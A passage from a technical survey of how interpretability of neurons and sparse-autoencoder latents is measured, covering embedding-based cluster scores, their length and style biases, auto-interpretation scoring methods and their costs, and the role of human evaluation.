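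The score also depends on the reference corpus and on the size of the window in which two words count as occurring together, which ranges from ten words to a whole document. Hoyle and colleagues surveyed papers on forty neural topic models and found that about three in four did not state which reference corpus they used. They also raise the concern that many of these models start from word vectors that already encode how often words occur together, so the models could produce topics with high NPMI without giving a reader a better account of the documents.

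### Scores for single neurons and latents

The monosemanticity score (MS) of Pach and colleagues applies to neurons and latents in models that process images. A separate image model supplies an embedding for each picture, and s_nm is the cosine similarity between pictures n and m. The unit's activations, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, are the values a_n. The score is the average similarity over all pairs of different pictures, with each pair weighted by the product of its activations:

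$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m}$$

The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead, but only a weighted average fits the scores it reports, which go up to 1.00.

For example, suppose three pictures have activations of 1, 0.8 and 0.1. The first two show koalas and have a similarity of 0.9. The third shows a hockey game and has a similarity of 0.1 to each koala picture. The koala pair has a weight of 0.8 and the other pairs have weights of 0.1 and 0.08, so the score is 0.738/0.98, or 0.75. An unweighted average of the three similarities would be 0.37. With weighting, the researcher doesn't have to choose how many top examples to include.

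Pach and colleagues trained SAEs on CLIP, a model that links images with text. The latents scored between 0.03 and 0.23 on average, depending on the layer and the SAE, while the original neurons averaged 0.0135. This supports the claim that SAEs separate concepts, but part of the gap comes from sparsity alone. A neuron that is somewhat active on every picture gives all pairs of pictures similar weights, so its score stays close to the average similarity of the whole image set, however alike its strongest examples are. This is probably why the neurons' scores were nearly identical, with a standard deviation of at most 0.0004.

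MS also captures something that reconstruction does not, and in one set of SAEs, choosing by MS would lead to the opposite sparsity setting from choosing by reconstruction. With about 50 active latents per image, these SAEs explained 74.9% of the variance and had an average MS of 0.07. With about one active latent, explained variance fell to 31.3% and average MS rose to 0.37.

SemanticLens, the toolkit from Dreyer and colleagues, uses only a neuron's top examples and crops each image to the part that activates the neuron. Clarity is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of the m examples' embeddings **v**:

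$$\text{Clarity} = \frac{1}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \cos(\mathbf{v}_i, \mathbf{v}_j)$$

To compare neurons with each other, SemanticLens represents neuron k by the average of its examples' embeddings, **θ**ₖ. The similarity of two neurons is the cosine between their averages, and the redundancy of a set of n neurons is the average similarity between each neuron and its closest match:

$$\text{Similarity}(k, j) = \cos(\boldsymbol{\theta}_k, \boldsymbol{\theta}_j) \qquad \text{Redundancy} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k} \max_{j \neq k} \cos(\boldsymbol{\theta}_k, \boldsymbol{\theta}_j)$$

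For polysemanticity, a clustering algorithm splits one neuron's examples into two groups, V₁ and V₂, and the measure is high if the groups point in different directions:

$$\text{Polysemanticity} = 1 - \cos\Big(\sum_{\mathbf{v} \in V_1} \mathbf{v},\ \sum_{\mathbf{v} \in V_2} \mathbf{v}\Big)$$

Polysemanticity separates two cases that clarity treats alike. Suppose one neuron has four examples, two identical pictures of parrots and two identical pictures of rulers, with no similarity between parrots and rulers. Two of the six pairs match, so clarity is 0.33. A second neuron has four loosely related pictures, and every pair has a similarity of 0.33, so its clarity is also 0.33. Polysemanticity is 1 for the first neuron, which has two distinct meanings, and 0.5 for the second, which has a single vague theme.

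Dreyer and colleagues caution that neurons with similar examples may have different functions. A model that has to tell zebras from boarfish needs both a neuron for zebra stripes and one for boarfish stripes, even though the two look redundant. Conversely, the sharded latents from the previous section could look unrelated under a measure that compares only their examples, because they fire on different words, even though they have nearly the same effect on the model's predictions.

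Both teams ran user studies in which people mostly agreed with the scores, but the scores still depend on which model supplies the embeddings.

### How the embedding changes the ranking

In some embedding spaces all vectors point in roughly the same direction, so even unrelated items have a high cosine similarity. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) reports an average similarity between images of 0.52 for CLIP, 0.33 for BLIP2 and 0.07 for DINOv3. The monosemanticity score (MS) was highest with CLIP's embeddings and lowest with DINOv3's. Pach and colleagues likewise report that the original neurons had an average MS of 0.0135 with embeddings from DINOv2 and about 0.48 with embeddings from a version of CLIP. An MS of 0.48 therefore means little unless the embedding is known.

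If changing the embedding moved every unit's score by the same amount, researchers could still use the scores to rank units. In Pach and colleagues' tests the broad conclusion did survive, as latents scored higher on average than neurons with either embedding. But the order of particular clusters can reverse. Suppose cluster A holds three comments about football, one short, one medium and one long. Cluster B holds three long comments, about cooking, tax and chess. A length-heavy embedding gives two comments a cosine similarity of 0.8 if their lengths match, plus 0.2 if their subjects match. A subject-heavy embedding swaps these weights. With 1 minus the cosine as the distance, the scores are:

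| | Clarity, length-heavy | Clarity, subject-heavy | Silhouette, length-heavy | Silhouette, subject-heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one subject, mixed lengths | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.12 | 0.78 |
| B: mixed subjects, one length | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.14 |

Under the length-heavy embedding, the long football comment is 0.8 away from the other football comments but only 0.2 away from cluster B, so its silhouette is −0.75. Most readers would label A "football" and see no pattern in B. But B's members are similar in length, and the length-heavy embedding would be the better choice for a latent that tracks text length.

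Real embeddings differ in the same way. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) took 20,000 long Reddit comments, cut them to various lengths, and calculated their average pairwise cosine similarity, which is the same formula as clarity. The comments and their subjects stayed the same, so only length could change the result:

| Embedding model | Random pairs of comments | Cut to 10 words | Cut to 150 words |
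|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.924 | 0.904 | 0.968 |
| BGE | 0.520 | 0.452 | 0.612 |

With DeBERTa, a "cluster" of long comments picked at random would score about 0.97, which looks excellent but is no evidence that the comments are related. DeBERTa was never trained to compare sentences, but BGE was, and its similarity rose even more. Not every embedding has this problem. Similarity for a third model, mpnet, stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 with no steady trend. *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) examined one embedding model on 4,410 examples and found no dimension strongly correlated with text length.

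Liu and Shu test whether text length drives a score by replacing every text with a random one of about the same length and recalculating the score. If the score hardly changes, length explains most of it. When they applied this test to an earlier finding that conservative Reddit comments had become more alike relative to liberal ones, the random replacements reproduced 81% of the difference. Subtracting the average embedding, a common remedy when embeddings are crowded together, did not remove the effect of length. After this subtraction, DeBERTa's similarity fell from 0.337 at 10 words to 0.026 at 40, then rose to 0.321 at 150. Comparing only texts of similar length worked better.

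Filus and Pokuciński compare images without an outside embedding. They describe each image by the set of latents active on it, and divide the number of latents two images share by the number active on either. If one image activates "wings", "beak" and "feathers" and another activates "wings", "feathers" and "sky", they share two of four latents, so their similarity is 0.5. A latent's score is the average similarity over pairs of images that activate it. In one example, a neuron for islands and musical instruments scored 0.12, and one for animals, textures, boats and food scored 0.05. MS scored both at about 0.3 and ranked them in the opposite order. The order without embeddings looks more sensible here, but this method has its own bias. A latent for the colour red would fire on cars, flowers and flags that have few other active latents in common, so it would score low however reliably it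 detected red.

Using embeddings from the model under study creates a different problem. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026) adapts MS to products by measuring similarity with the recommender's own item embeddings. If a latent responds to a direction in those embeddings, the items that activate it share that direction, so some similarity is guaranteed whether or not a person would see it.

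### Surface traits and scattered concepts

Surface traits other than length, including writing style, can also hold a cluster together. Miller and Alexander (2024), in *Human-Interpretable Clustering of Short-Text Using Large Language Models*, grouped 38,639 Twitter biographies into ten clusters by several methods. One method put biographies with rare words together, and another produced clusters of quotations and of emojis. Reviewers struggled to name such clusters, though the quotation and emoji clusters do have a describable pattern. *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026) reports that passages by a single author, such as Proust or Céline, lay close together even though their topics varied. *Embedding Style Beyond Topics* (2025) likewise finds that style affects how spread out embeddings are. Grouping by form is fine if the unit really does track form, but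 it becomes a problem when a researcher takes a high score as evidence of a shared subject.

A low score for an interpretable latent is the more worrying error for safety work. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that clarity is low when a concept is abstract and its examples look unrelated at first glance. For example, a latent for deception might fire on a forged invoice, a phishing email and a character lying in a novel. An embedding that mostly reflects subject and genre would place these far apart, so the latent would score badly. The same metric would give a score close to 1 to a latent that fires on a single copyright notice repeated across thousands of web pages.

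Selecting for similarity therefore favours narrow units. The examples for a dog latent are almost always less alike than those for a latent for one breed, though people understand both. In Pach and colleagues' largest SAEs, which had 64 times as many latents as the layer had dimensions, the best latents reached an MS of 1.00. The worst scored about −0.1, which is possible only if roughly ten images or fewer account for most of a latent's activation. So some latents in these SAEs fire on very few images, and a perfect score could come from a latent that fires on two copies of the same picture. The average MS was lower in these SAEs than in medium-sized ones, so reporting only the best latents would be misleading.

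### The number of clusters

Someone also has to choose the number of clusters, and the choice changes the score. For example, eight texts might lie on a line, with two about cats at 0 and 1, two about dogs at 3 and 4, two about tax at 20 and 21, and two about law at 23 and 24. Four clusters give an average silhouette of 0.66. Merging them into "pets" and "public affairs" raises it to 0.88. The higher score reflects wider gaps rather than better understanding, since a person could label either version.

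Researchers often choose the number of clusters by trying several and keeping the one with the highest silhouette score. *From Topology to Retrieval* (2025), for example, tried 3, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The method can work, as in *Claim2Vec* (2026), which groups fact-checked claims and reports that silhouette peaked at nearly the same number of clusters as agreement with the correct labels. However, that test covered only cluster counts within 10% of the true number and used an embedding made for comparing such claims.

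The averaging method also matters. Pavlopoulos and colleagues generated one group of 2,300 points and three groups of 100. The average silhouette over clusters, with equal samples from each, was highest at the correct number of clusters, four, while the average over points was highest at a different number. Even the number of clusters with the best silhouette may not suit the purpose. In *A Cascaded Unsupervised-Supervised NLP Pipeline for Detecting Accusatory Language in Public Procurement* (2026), one search for the best silhouette ended at three clusters. But the researchers wanted to isolate accusatory phrases, so they also counted how many of those phrases fell into a single cluster.

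Comparing silhouettes across embeddings is harder still, because a raw score reflects how spread out the distances are as well as how good the clusters are. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) corrects for this by drawing 2,000 random groupings with the same cluster sizes, subtracting their average silhouette μ from the real score S and dividing by their standard deviation σ:

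$$S^* = \frac{S - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose one embedding gives a silhouette of 0.30, and random groupings average −0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.02, so the adjusted score is 16. Another embedding gives 0.40, but its random groupings have a standard deviation of 0.06 around the same average, so its adjusted score is only 7. The adjustment makes different embeddings easier to compare, but it doesn't show what the members of a cluster have in common. If an embedding depends heavily on length, clusters sorted purely by length would still score far above random groupings.

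## Auto-interpretation scores and the case for them

A cluster quality score can show that a unit's examples are alike without showing what they have in common. In auto-interpretation, one language model, the explainer, reads examples that activate a unit and writes an explanation of what they share. Another, the scorer, uses the explanation to predict the unit's activity on texts not shown to the explainer. The auto-interpretation score measures how accurate these predictions are.

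### Prediction as a test of an explanation

An explanation that lets a reader predict a unit's activity on new text must contain some information about the unit. Testing these predictions can also expose an explanation that is too broad. For example, raters who see only activating texts would accept "place names" as an explanation of the Golden Gate Bridge latent. A scorer can also handle an abstract concept such as deception, even though an embedding might place examples of it far apart.

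The results of Paulo and colleagues support this argument. On one of their tests, where guessing would score about 0.5, explanations by the language model Llama 3.1 70B had a median score of 0.76. Explanations that a person wrote for 100 latents scored 0.75, and randomly assigned explanations scored 0.51. The scores therefore depend on the explanation's content, and by this measure the model explains latents about as well as a person does. Scores on the same test had a Spearman correlation of 0.69 with human ratings.

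### Explain, simulate, correlate

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the basic method and applied it to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes the procedure. GPT-4 reads the 20 texts, out of 50,000, that activate a neuron most strongly, along with the activation on each token, and writes a short explanation of the neuron. GPT-4 then acts as a simulator, using the explanation to predict how active the neuron is on each token of a text. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and true activations.

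For example, suppose a unit is active on "stop" only when it follows "don't", and the explanation is "the word 'stop'". In "Please don't stop now, the bus stop is near me", the simulator marks both uses of "stop", but the unit is active only on the first. Treating each word as a token, the score is 0.67. In a text where "stop" appears only after "don't", the same explanation would score 1.

A neuron may be inactive on nearly all random texts, which leaves little to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported scores on a mixture of strongly activating and random texts. In a post about the work, OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8. The vast majority of explanations scored poorly.

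Low scores could be due to the neurons, since many of them have several meanings. Bills and colleagues tested this by searching for directions that were easier to explain. They started from random directions, had GPT-4 explain each one, adjusted the direction to fit the simulated activations better, and repeated the process. The average score in one layer was 0.718 for these directions and 0.147 for its neurons. The gain is partly a result of optimising the directions for the score, but it shows that the method can give high scores for suitable units.

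Correlation measures whether the guesses resemble the activations, and says nothing about whether the errors matter to the model. Bills and colleagues' ablation score addresses this by putting the guesses into the model in place of the neuron's real activations:

$$\text{Ablation score} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{JSD}\big(m(x, n = s(x)),\, m(x)\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{JSD}\big(m(x, n = \mu),\, m(x)\big)\big]}$$

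Here m(x) is the model's predictions on text x, s(x) is the simulator's guesses, and JSD (Jensen-Shannon divergence) measures how far apart two sets of predictions are, averaged over tokens. The denominator is the damage from fixing neuron n at its average activation μ. If substituting the guesses does a quarter as much damage, the score is 0.75. This test takes a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy.

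### The pipeline for latents

Paulo and colleagues adapted the method to SAEs with hundreds of thousands of latents. Their pipeline has four steps:

1. Collect activations. The researchers run the model on ten million tokens of text, in passages of 256 tokens, and record where each latent is active. The choice of text matters. In an SAE with 131,000 latents, 15% were never active on a sample of web text, but only 1% were never active on another collection, closer to the SAE's training data.
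2. Sample examples. For each latent they pick 40 passages of 32 tokens, either from the strongest activations or from the whole range. A latent that depends on a longer stretch of text will probably get a poor explanation.
3. Write the explanation. The explainer sees the passages with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed. Showing 40 examples instead of 10 raised the median score from 0.73 to 0.76, while showing 60 gave no further gain. Asking the explainer to reason step by step made little difference.
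4. Score the explanation. The scorer receives the explanation with a mixture of activating and non-activating texts, typically 100 of each, and tries to tell them apart.

Step 4 treats an explanation as a yes-or-no classifier. Paulo and colleagues argue that this suits latents better than simulation does. A latent is inactive on nearly all text, so knowing when it activates matters more than knowing exactly how strongly.

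### Five alternatives to simulation

In detection, the scorer receives whole, unmarked texts and predicts which ones activate the latent. In fuzzing, some tokens in each text are marked, and the scorer classifies whether the marks fit the explanation. For a fuzzing test described in a 2024 post, EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, took seven activating examples from each decile of activation strength. It marked the activating tokens in five of them and randomly chosen inactive tokens in the other two. Both tests are scored by accuracy, or by balanced accuracy when the numbers of positive and negative examples differ.

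One of Paulo and colleagues' latents shows how the two tests can give different results. Its explanation describes "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", often in a formal tone. The latent activates, for example, on the token "is" in "For instance, this is technically correct syntax".

In detection, the scorer wrongly rejected this text. It also wrongly accepted a sentence beginning "Neuroscientist Jack Gallant calls the research", which does not activate the latent. The detection score was 0.43, or about 86 right answers on 200 texts, which is fewer than guessing would give. In fuzzing, "is" was marked, and the scorer accepted the text because "is" is a linking verb. The fuzzing score was 0.90, or about 180 right out of 200. The explanation would have looked excellent if judged by fuzzing alone. It names the right kind of token but is too vague about where that token has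 to appear.

Surprisal scoring uses a language model's ability to predict text instead of asking it a question. A good explanation should make activating texts easier to predict. For text x and explanation z, the value of the explanation is

$$V(x) = \log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid \tilde{z})$$

where z̃ is the stock description "Various unrelated sentences". The score is the AUROC of V. Embedding scoring also uses AUROC, but ranks texts by the cosine similarity between their embeddings and the embedding of the explanation. It treats the explanation as a search query and the activating texts as the documents to find.

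Intervention scoring measures a latent's effect on what the model writes. The researchers let the model continue a prompt x twice, once normally and once with the latent changed, usually by increasing its activation. The scorer reads each continuation and assigns a probability to the explanation z:

$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{i}\big[\log p(z \mid i)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{g}\big[\log p(z \mid g)\big]\Big]$$

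Here i is the altered continuation and g the normal one. If altering the latent raises the probability of "fruits and vegetables" from 2% to 10%, that prompt contributes ln 5, about 1.6. A strong enough intervention could make any model repeat one word, which is easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare interventions only when they shift the model's next-token predictions by the same amount.

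### What scoring costs

Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 latents on 100 texts each with two different scorers:

| Method | Llama 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | $18,700 | $219,100 |

Embedding scoring costs about $50, because it needs only a small embedding model. Simulating all tokens at once requires the scorer's probabilities for the tokens in its prompt. The providers of leading closed models did not offer these, so anyone using such a model had to pay for the token-by-token version. Writing the explanations costs only about $200 for a million latents.

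At these rates, detection with Llama on the nearly 12 million active latents in Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE would cost about $71,000, which a well-funded research group could afford. Token-by-token simulation with Claude would cost about $26 million.

However, a smaller scorer can underestimate an explanation. The same explanations received a median fuzzing score of 0.70 from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama and 0.76 from the 70-billion version. Claude matched the larger Llama on fuzzing but did better on simulation, which is harder.

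### What each score rewards

Paulo and colleagues computed five of these scores for the same 800 explanations. Simulation and fuzzing, which both depend on picking the right tokens, had a Spearman correlation of 0.75. Embedding and surprisal, which depend on the text as a whole, correlated at 0.79. Agreement between the two groups was weak, at 0.28 for simulation and embedding and 0.15 for simulation and surprisal. Detection lay in between, correlating at 0.73 with fuzzing and 0.44 with simulation.

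Individual latents show where the differences come from:

| What the explanation describes | Higher score | Lower score | Reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web addresses with query parameters | Fuzzing 0.97 | Simulation 0.19 | Spotting a marked address is easy, but the simulator must say which part of it is active |
| Logical operators and conjunctions | Simulation 0.73 | Embedding 0.43 | The active token is "plus", but texts containing "plus" can be about anything |
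| Words for movement or progression | Embedding 0.74 | Simulation 0.04 | Most activating texts mention motion, but the simulator picks the wrong words |

A score therefore partly measures whether the latent suits the test. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one test, since a disagreement between the scores often shows what is wrong with an explanation.

Every method that uses random texts as counterexamples is poor at detecting over-broad explanations. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". Half of what the explanation predicts is wrong. Simulation would reveal this only if one of the five random texts contained "2001". If one text in 1,000 contains it, the chance of this is about 0.5%, so the explanation would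 nearly always get a perfect score.

Huang and colleagues then audited 300 of the GPT-2 XL explanations that had scored at least 0.8. They had a language model list words and phrases that fit each explanation, put them into sentences, and checked whether the neuron was active. It was active on 64% of them. They also searched for text that did activate the neuron, and only 50% of it fitted the explanation. One neuron explained as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" and "Philadelphia" but not on "Thursday". Among these explanations, higher simulation scores did not go with better audit results (the correlation was −0.1). All 300 came from the top of the scale, which limits how strong a correlation could appear.

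Detection has a similar weakness. Most latents are active on less than 0.1% of text, so random counterexamples are usually as easy to spot as unrelated intruders. In a harder test by EleutherAI, a language model wrote ten new texts from each explanation. For a significant fraction of explanations, the new texts did not activate the latent. The model may have written poor examples in some cases, but the result suggests that many explanations leave out necessary context.

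### Strong examples or the whole range

The examples shown to the explainer affect both the explanation and its score. The latent for "buffer", "buff" and "Buffy" from an earlier section did better when the explainer saw its whole range. A latent for food did much worse:

| Latent | Examples shown | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer, buff, Buffy | Strongest only | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Buffer, buff, Buffy | Whole range | 0.95 | 0.93 |
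| Food and leftovers | Strongest only | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Food and leftovers | Whole range | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The explanation generated from the first latent's strongest examples was too narrow. For the second latent, including weaker examples obscured the pattern, and the explainer gave only a vague statement about prepositions and articles.

Paulo and colleagues found that sampling examples from across the activation range raised the median fuzzing score slightly, to 0.77 from 0.73 with the strongest examples only. Explanations from the strongest examples were better at rejecting non-activating texts, but their accuracy fell faster on weaker activations. If the scorer also sees only the strongest examples, this loss is hidden and a narrow explanation looks complete. *Beyond Top Activations* makes the same case for vision models and argues for correlating explanations with activity over a neuron's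 full range.

Purely random sampling, however, rarely picks up strong activations, because most activations are weak. As a compromise, *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) sorts activations into 20 bins by strength and gives each activation in a bin of size n a weight of 1/n^0.9. A bin with 10,000 activations then has only about twice the total weight of a bin with ten, so the sample given to the explainer includes both common and rare cases.

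### Latents with a clear effect on output

Some latents are easier to understand by what they make the model write. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model produce words about reputation, although the texts that activate it have no simple description. Its detection score was 0.6. EleutherAI found another, in the language model Pythia, that is active on assorted function words and punctuation but promotes "she", "her" and "herself" as the next word. The right explanation is that it promotes gendered pronouns. To predict its activity from that explanation, a scorer would have to work out when Pythia is about to write such a pronoun, which means imitating much of Pythia's computation.

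OpenAI acknowledged from the start that an explanation's score doesn't show how the model uses the neuron. A neuron that is active on full stops might cause the model to capitalise the next word, or might help it count sentences, and the explanation "full stops" would score well in both cases.

Paulo and colleagues tested whether these latents explain some of the low scores. They gave latents in a late layer of the language model Gemma 2 9B two explanations each. One was based on inputs and scored by fuzzing, and the other was based on effects and scored by intervention. The two scores were slightly negatively correlated, so latents with low fuzzing scores tended weakly to have effects that were easier to describe. The correlation was weaker in early layers, where interventions had few describable effects, and in the last layer, for unclear reasons. Discarding every latent with a low fuzzing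 score will therefore remove some that have a clear role in the model's output.

A high score on inputs does not guarantee that the neuron affects outputs either. Huang and colleagues took tasks such as completing "The year after 2023 is" and replaced the activation of a neuron labelled "years" with its value from a prompt about a different year. If the neuron carried the year, the answer should change to match. They found no evidence that the neurons had this role. The explanations may still correctly describe which inputs activate the neurons, since a model could represent the year across many neurons and depend little on any one of them.

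A practical remedy is to give the explainer evidence of both what activates a latent and how the latent affects output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) describes explanations written from either the tokens that become more likely when a latent is stimulated or the tokens that its direction most directly promotes. These explanations predicted effects on output better than ones based on activating texts. Explanations that combined both kinds of evidence did best on both input and output tests. The output-based explanations also helped the researchers find texts that activated latents previously thought to be dead.

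### FADE

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) splits the match between a unit and its explanation into four measurements, so a low score also indicates what went wrong.

Clarity measures whether the explanation is precise enough to produce activating text. A language model writes texts from the explanation, and the researchers compare the unit's activations on them with its activations on random natural text:

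$$\text{Clarity} = |\,2 \times \text{AUROC} - 1\,|$$

The score is 0 if the two sets of activations overlap completely and 1 if they are fully separate. Responsiveness uses the same formula on natural texts only. A language model rates how clearly each text expresses the concept, and the researchers drop the borderline cases and compare the rest.

Purity uses the same rated texts but concentrates on the strongest activations. Its formula is average precision:

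$$\text{Purity} = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\, p_j$$

With texts ranked from strongest to weakest activation, pⱼ is the share of the first j texts that express the concept, and rⱼ is the share of all texts expressing the concept that are among those j. Suppose 2 of 100 texts express the concept, and they rank third and fourth. Nearly every other text ranks below them, so responsiveness is 0.96. But the top two texts don't express the concept, so purity is ½ × ⅓ + ½ × ½, or 0.42. A polysemantic unit can produce this pattern when its explanation covers only one of its meanings.

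Faithfulness measures the effect on output. The researchers multiply the unit's activation by various factors, let the model continue random texts, and record the share of continuations that express the concept. If R₀ is the share with the unit set to zero and R_max the highest share for any factor, then

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{\max(R_{\max} - R_0,\, 0)}{1 - R_0}$$

An increase from 10% to 40% gives 0.33. The formula ignores decreases, so a unit that suppresses a concept scores 0.

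In one of Puri and colleagues' examples, a latent responds to the phrase "under someone's belt", but its explanation is "belt". Responsiveness and purity are high because the texts that strongly activate the latent contain the word, but clarity is low because a model that writes sentences about belts will rarely use the idiom. A single score based on natural text would not have revealed the problem.

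Puri and colleagues also checked what simulation scores don't measure. They used explanations of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B from an explainer tuned for high simulation scores. The top tenth of explanations by simulation score had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the average, and worse purity. On SAE latents, explanations based on promoted tokens had the highest faithfulness (0.29, against 0.21 for Puri and colleagues' own explanations from activating texts) but much lower clarity (0.38 against 0.57).

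The choice of test may also affect which SAE scores higher. Paulo and colleagues found higher fuzzing and detection scores for an SAE with 131,000 latents than for one with 16,000. Puri and colleagues found lower scores on all four measurements for 65,000 latents than for 16,000, and suggest that finer distinctions are harder to put into words. They studied a smaller version of Gemma 2, so some of the difference may be due to the model.

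### Scoring an explanation by its neighbours

Mercorio, Pallucchini and colleagues (2025), in *SFAL*, avoid the scorer altogether. They assume that latents with similar meanings tend to be active together, and check whether the explanations reflect this. For each latent they make two ranked lists of neighbours. One contains the latents whose explanations have the most similar embeddings. The other contains those most often active in the same passages, according to the phi coefficient:

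$$\phi = \frac{m_{11}m_{00} - m_{10}m_{01}}{\sqrt{m_{1\bullet}\, m_{0\bullet}\, m_{\bullet 1}\, m_{\bullet 0}}}$$

Here m₁₁ is the number of passages where both latents are active, m₀₀ the number where neither is, and m₁₀ and m₀₁ the numbers where only one is. The terms under the root are the total numbers of passages where each latent is active and where it is inactive. If two latents are each active in 100 of 10,000 passages and share 80 of them, φ is 0.80. The final score measures how well the two lists agree, with more weight on the top places.

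The experiments took two hours on one graphics processor. The method agreed with human ratings more closely than fuzzing did for one model and slightly less closely for another. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of latents, so 12 million latents would form about 72 trillion pairs.

The assumption also fails for latents that occur together but mean different things, such as one for a verb and one for its usual object. Because the score compares explanations with each other, a group of related latents could score well if the explainer misdescribed all of them in the same way.

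### Structured descriptions

Some of the difficulty comes from the ambiguity of ordinary language. Huang and colleagues point out that the explanation "years between 2000 and 2003" may or may not include 2000 and 2003. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaces free text with a small formal language. A symbol matches an exact string, a lexeme matches any form of a word, and a field matches a category such as colours. The explainer can combine these, make parts optional, or restrict them to a context such as politics. For example, `[:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:]` matches "expected to" and "expects to".

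These descriptions scored about as well as ordinary ones on tests that included detection, fuzzing and the FADE measurements. They were also shorter, with a median of 41 characters against 139 for a common free-text method. When the explainer was given different examples of the same latent, it produced an identical description 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0% for two free-text methods. Consistent wording makes it easier to notice that two latents do the same thing.

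Boggust and colleagues also gave descriptions to 24 AI experts, who wrote phrases that should activate a latent and one similar phrase that should not. For 9 of 12 latents, the structured description worked at least as well as the free-text one. The free-text description of the "expected to" latent added that the phrase indicates anticipation, which misled one participant into thinking a sentence quoting the phrase would not activate the latent.

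Short descriptions can also leave out too much. The field "musician", used for a latent that activates on famous performers such as Taylor Swift, wrongly suggests that "guitarist" would activate it too. Another latent activates on days of the week within full sentences, but its field, "days of the week", led many participants to write a single word, which activated it only slightly.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues describe some units without an explainer. They work out from the model's weights which tokens should activate a unit, keep those that do when they run the model, and use that list as the description. This works as well as or better than existing methods on units that respond to particular tokens regardless of context. For units that depend on context, they still use a language model to write the explanation.

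## The case for keeping people as the standard

Auto-interpretation can run from start to finish without a person reading anything. Critics object that interpretability is meant to help people understand models. If a unit is interpretable only when people can understand it, a language model's success at predicting the unit's behaviour is indirect evidence of interpretability, and someone has to check how well such success matches human understanding.

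### Understanding by people as the definition

Paulo and Belrose state this view most directly, calling human evaluation the gold standard and language-model evaluators "valid only insofar as their judgments correlate strongly with those of humans". *AutoPsych* presents a framework for automating perception experiments to avoid running them on people, but it also describes human experiments as the gold standard for this kind of comparison.

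The definition matters because an explanation can predict a unit well without helping anyone understand it. Suppose an explanation is a list of 400 words that activate a latent. A scorer could get a nearly perfect detection score by checking each text against the list, but a person might read the list and still not know what the words have in common. Feldhus and Kopf treat readability as a separate quality for people to judge, because a description can be accurate but incomprehensible. They also point out that simulation depends on a second opaque model, so a high score may reflect the simulator's skill at matching patterns more than the quality of the description.

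Proxy metrics can still be used, but a metric is only as trustworthy as the human checks used to validate it, and only for the kinds of unit those checks covered. A score that agrees with people on neurons that detect animals in photographs may still fail on latents for deception.

### How often researchers ask people

Feldhus and Kopf found that human evaluation is less common in this field than in related areas of language research. Their survey lists seven studies that used it in some form, compared with ten that used the correlation between simulated and real activations. They suggest this is because labelling what a polysemantic unit does is difficult, expensive and often ambiguous, and because the field has traditionally written explanations for experts who debug models, not for the general public. The intended audience also matters when deciding which people should be the standard,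 since a random member of the public can't judge an explanation that depends on programming or medicine.

Some recent papers include a small human check. *C$^{2}$R* (2026), which proposes a new way to train SAEs, compared the language model GPT-5-mini with three annotators on 30 latents. The model matched the annotators 97.3% of the time, and the scores derived from their answers had a Pearson correlation of 0.74. The researchers concluded that GPT-5-mini was a suitable substitute. But with only 30 latents, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9.

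In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read descriptions of units and predicted whether each unit would activate on a given passage. Their averaged predictions were right for 27 of 30 passages. The 30 units came from the 60 with the highest automatic scores, so the test shows that experts can use high-scoring descriptions, but not whether they would have predicted less accurately with low-scoring ones.

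In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) avoid new user studies by reusing labels that people have already given to images. They match latents to these labels, then test the matches on pairs of synthetic images that differ in exactly one attribute. By this measure, medium-sized dictionaries were more interpretable than very large ones. The method keeps human judgement as the reference with little extra work, but it can't score a latent on a concept that nobody labelled.

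### What the strongest examples leave out

The case against using people as the standard is that they are slow, expensive and inconsistent, and that researchers usually ask them the wrong question. The usual rating task shows people only the strongest examples, so it measures only recall, the share of activating examples that fit the explanation.

For example, suppose a neuron is fully active on 50 photographs of ibexes, a kind of wild goat, and inactive on the other 49,950 photographs in a collection. Of all the photographs, 20,000 show some animal, and 25 of the ibexes are young. Three explanations would score as follows:

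| Explanation | Recall | AUROC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibex | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 100% | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Young ibex | 50% | over 0.99 | 0.71 |

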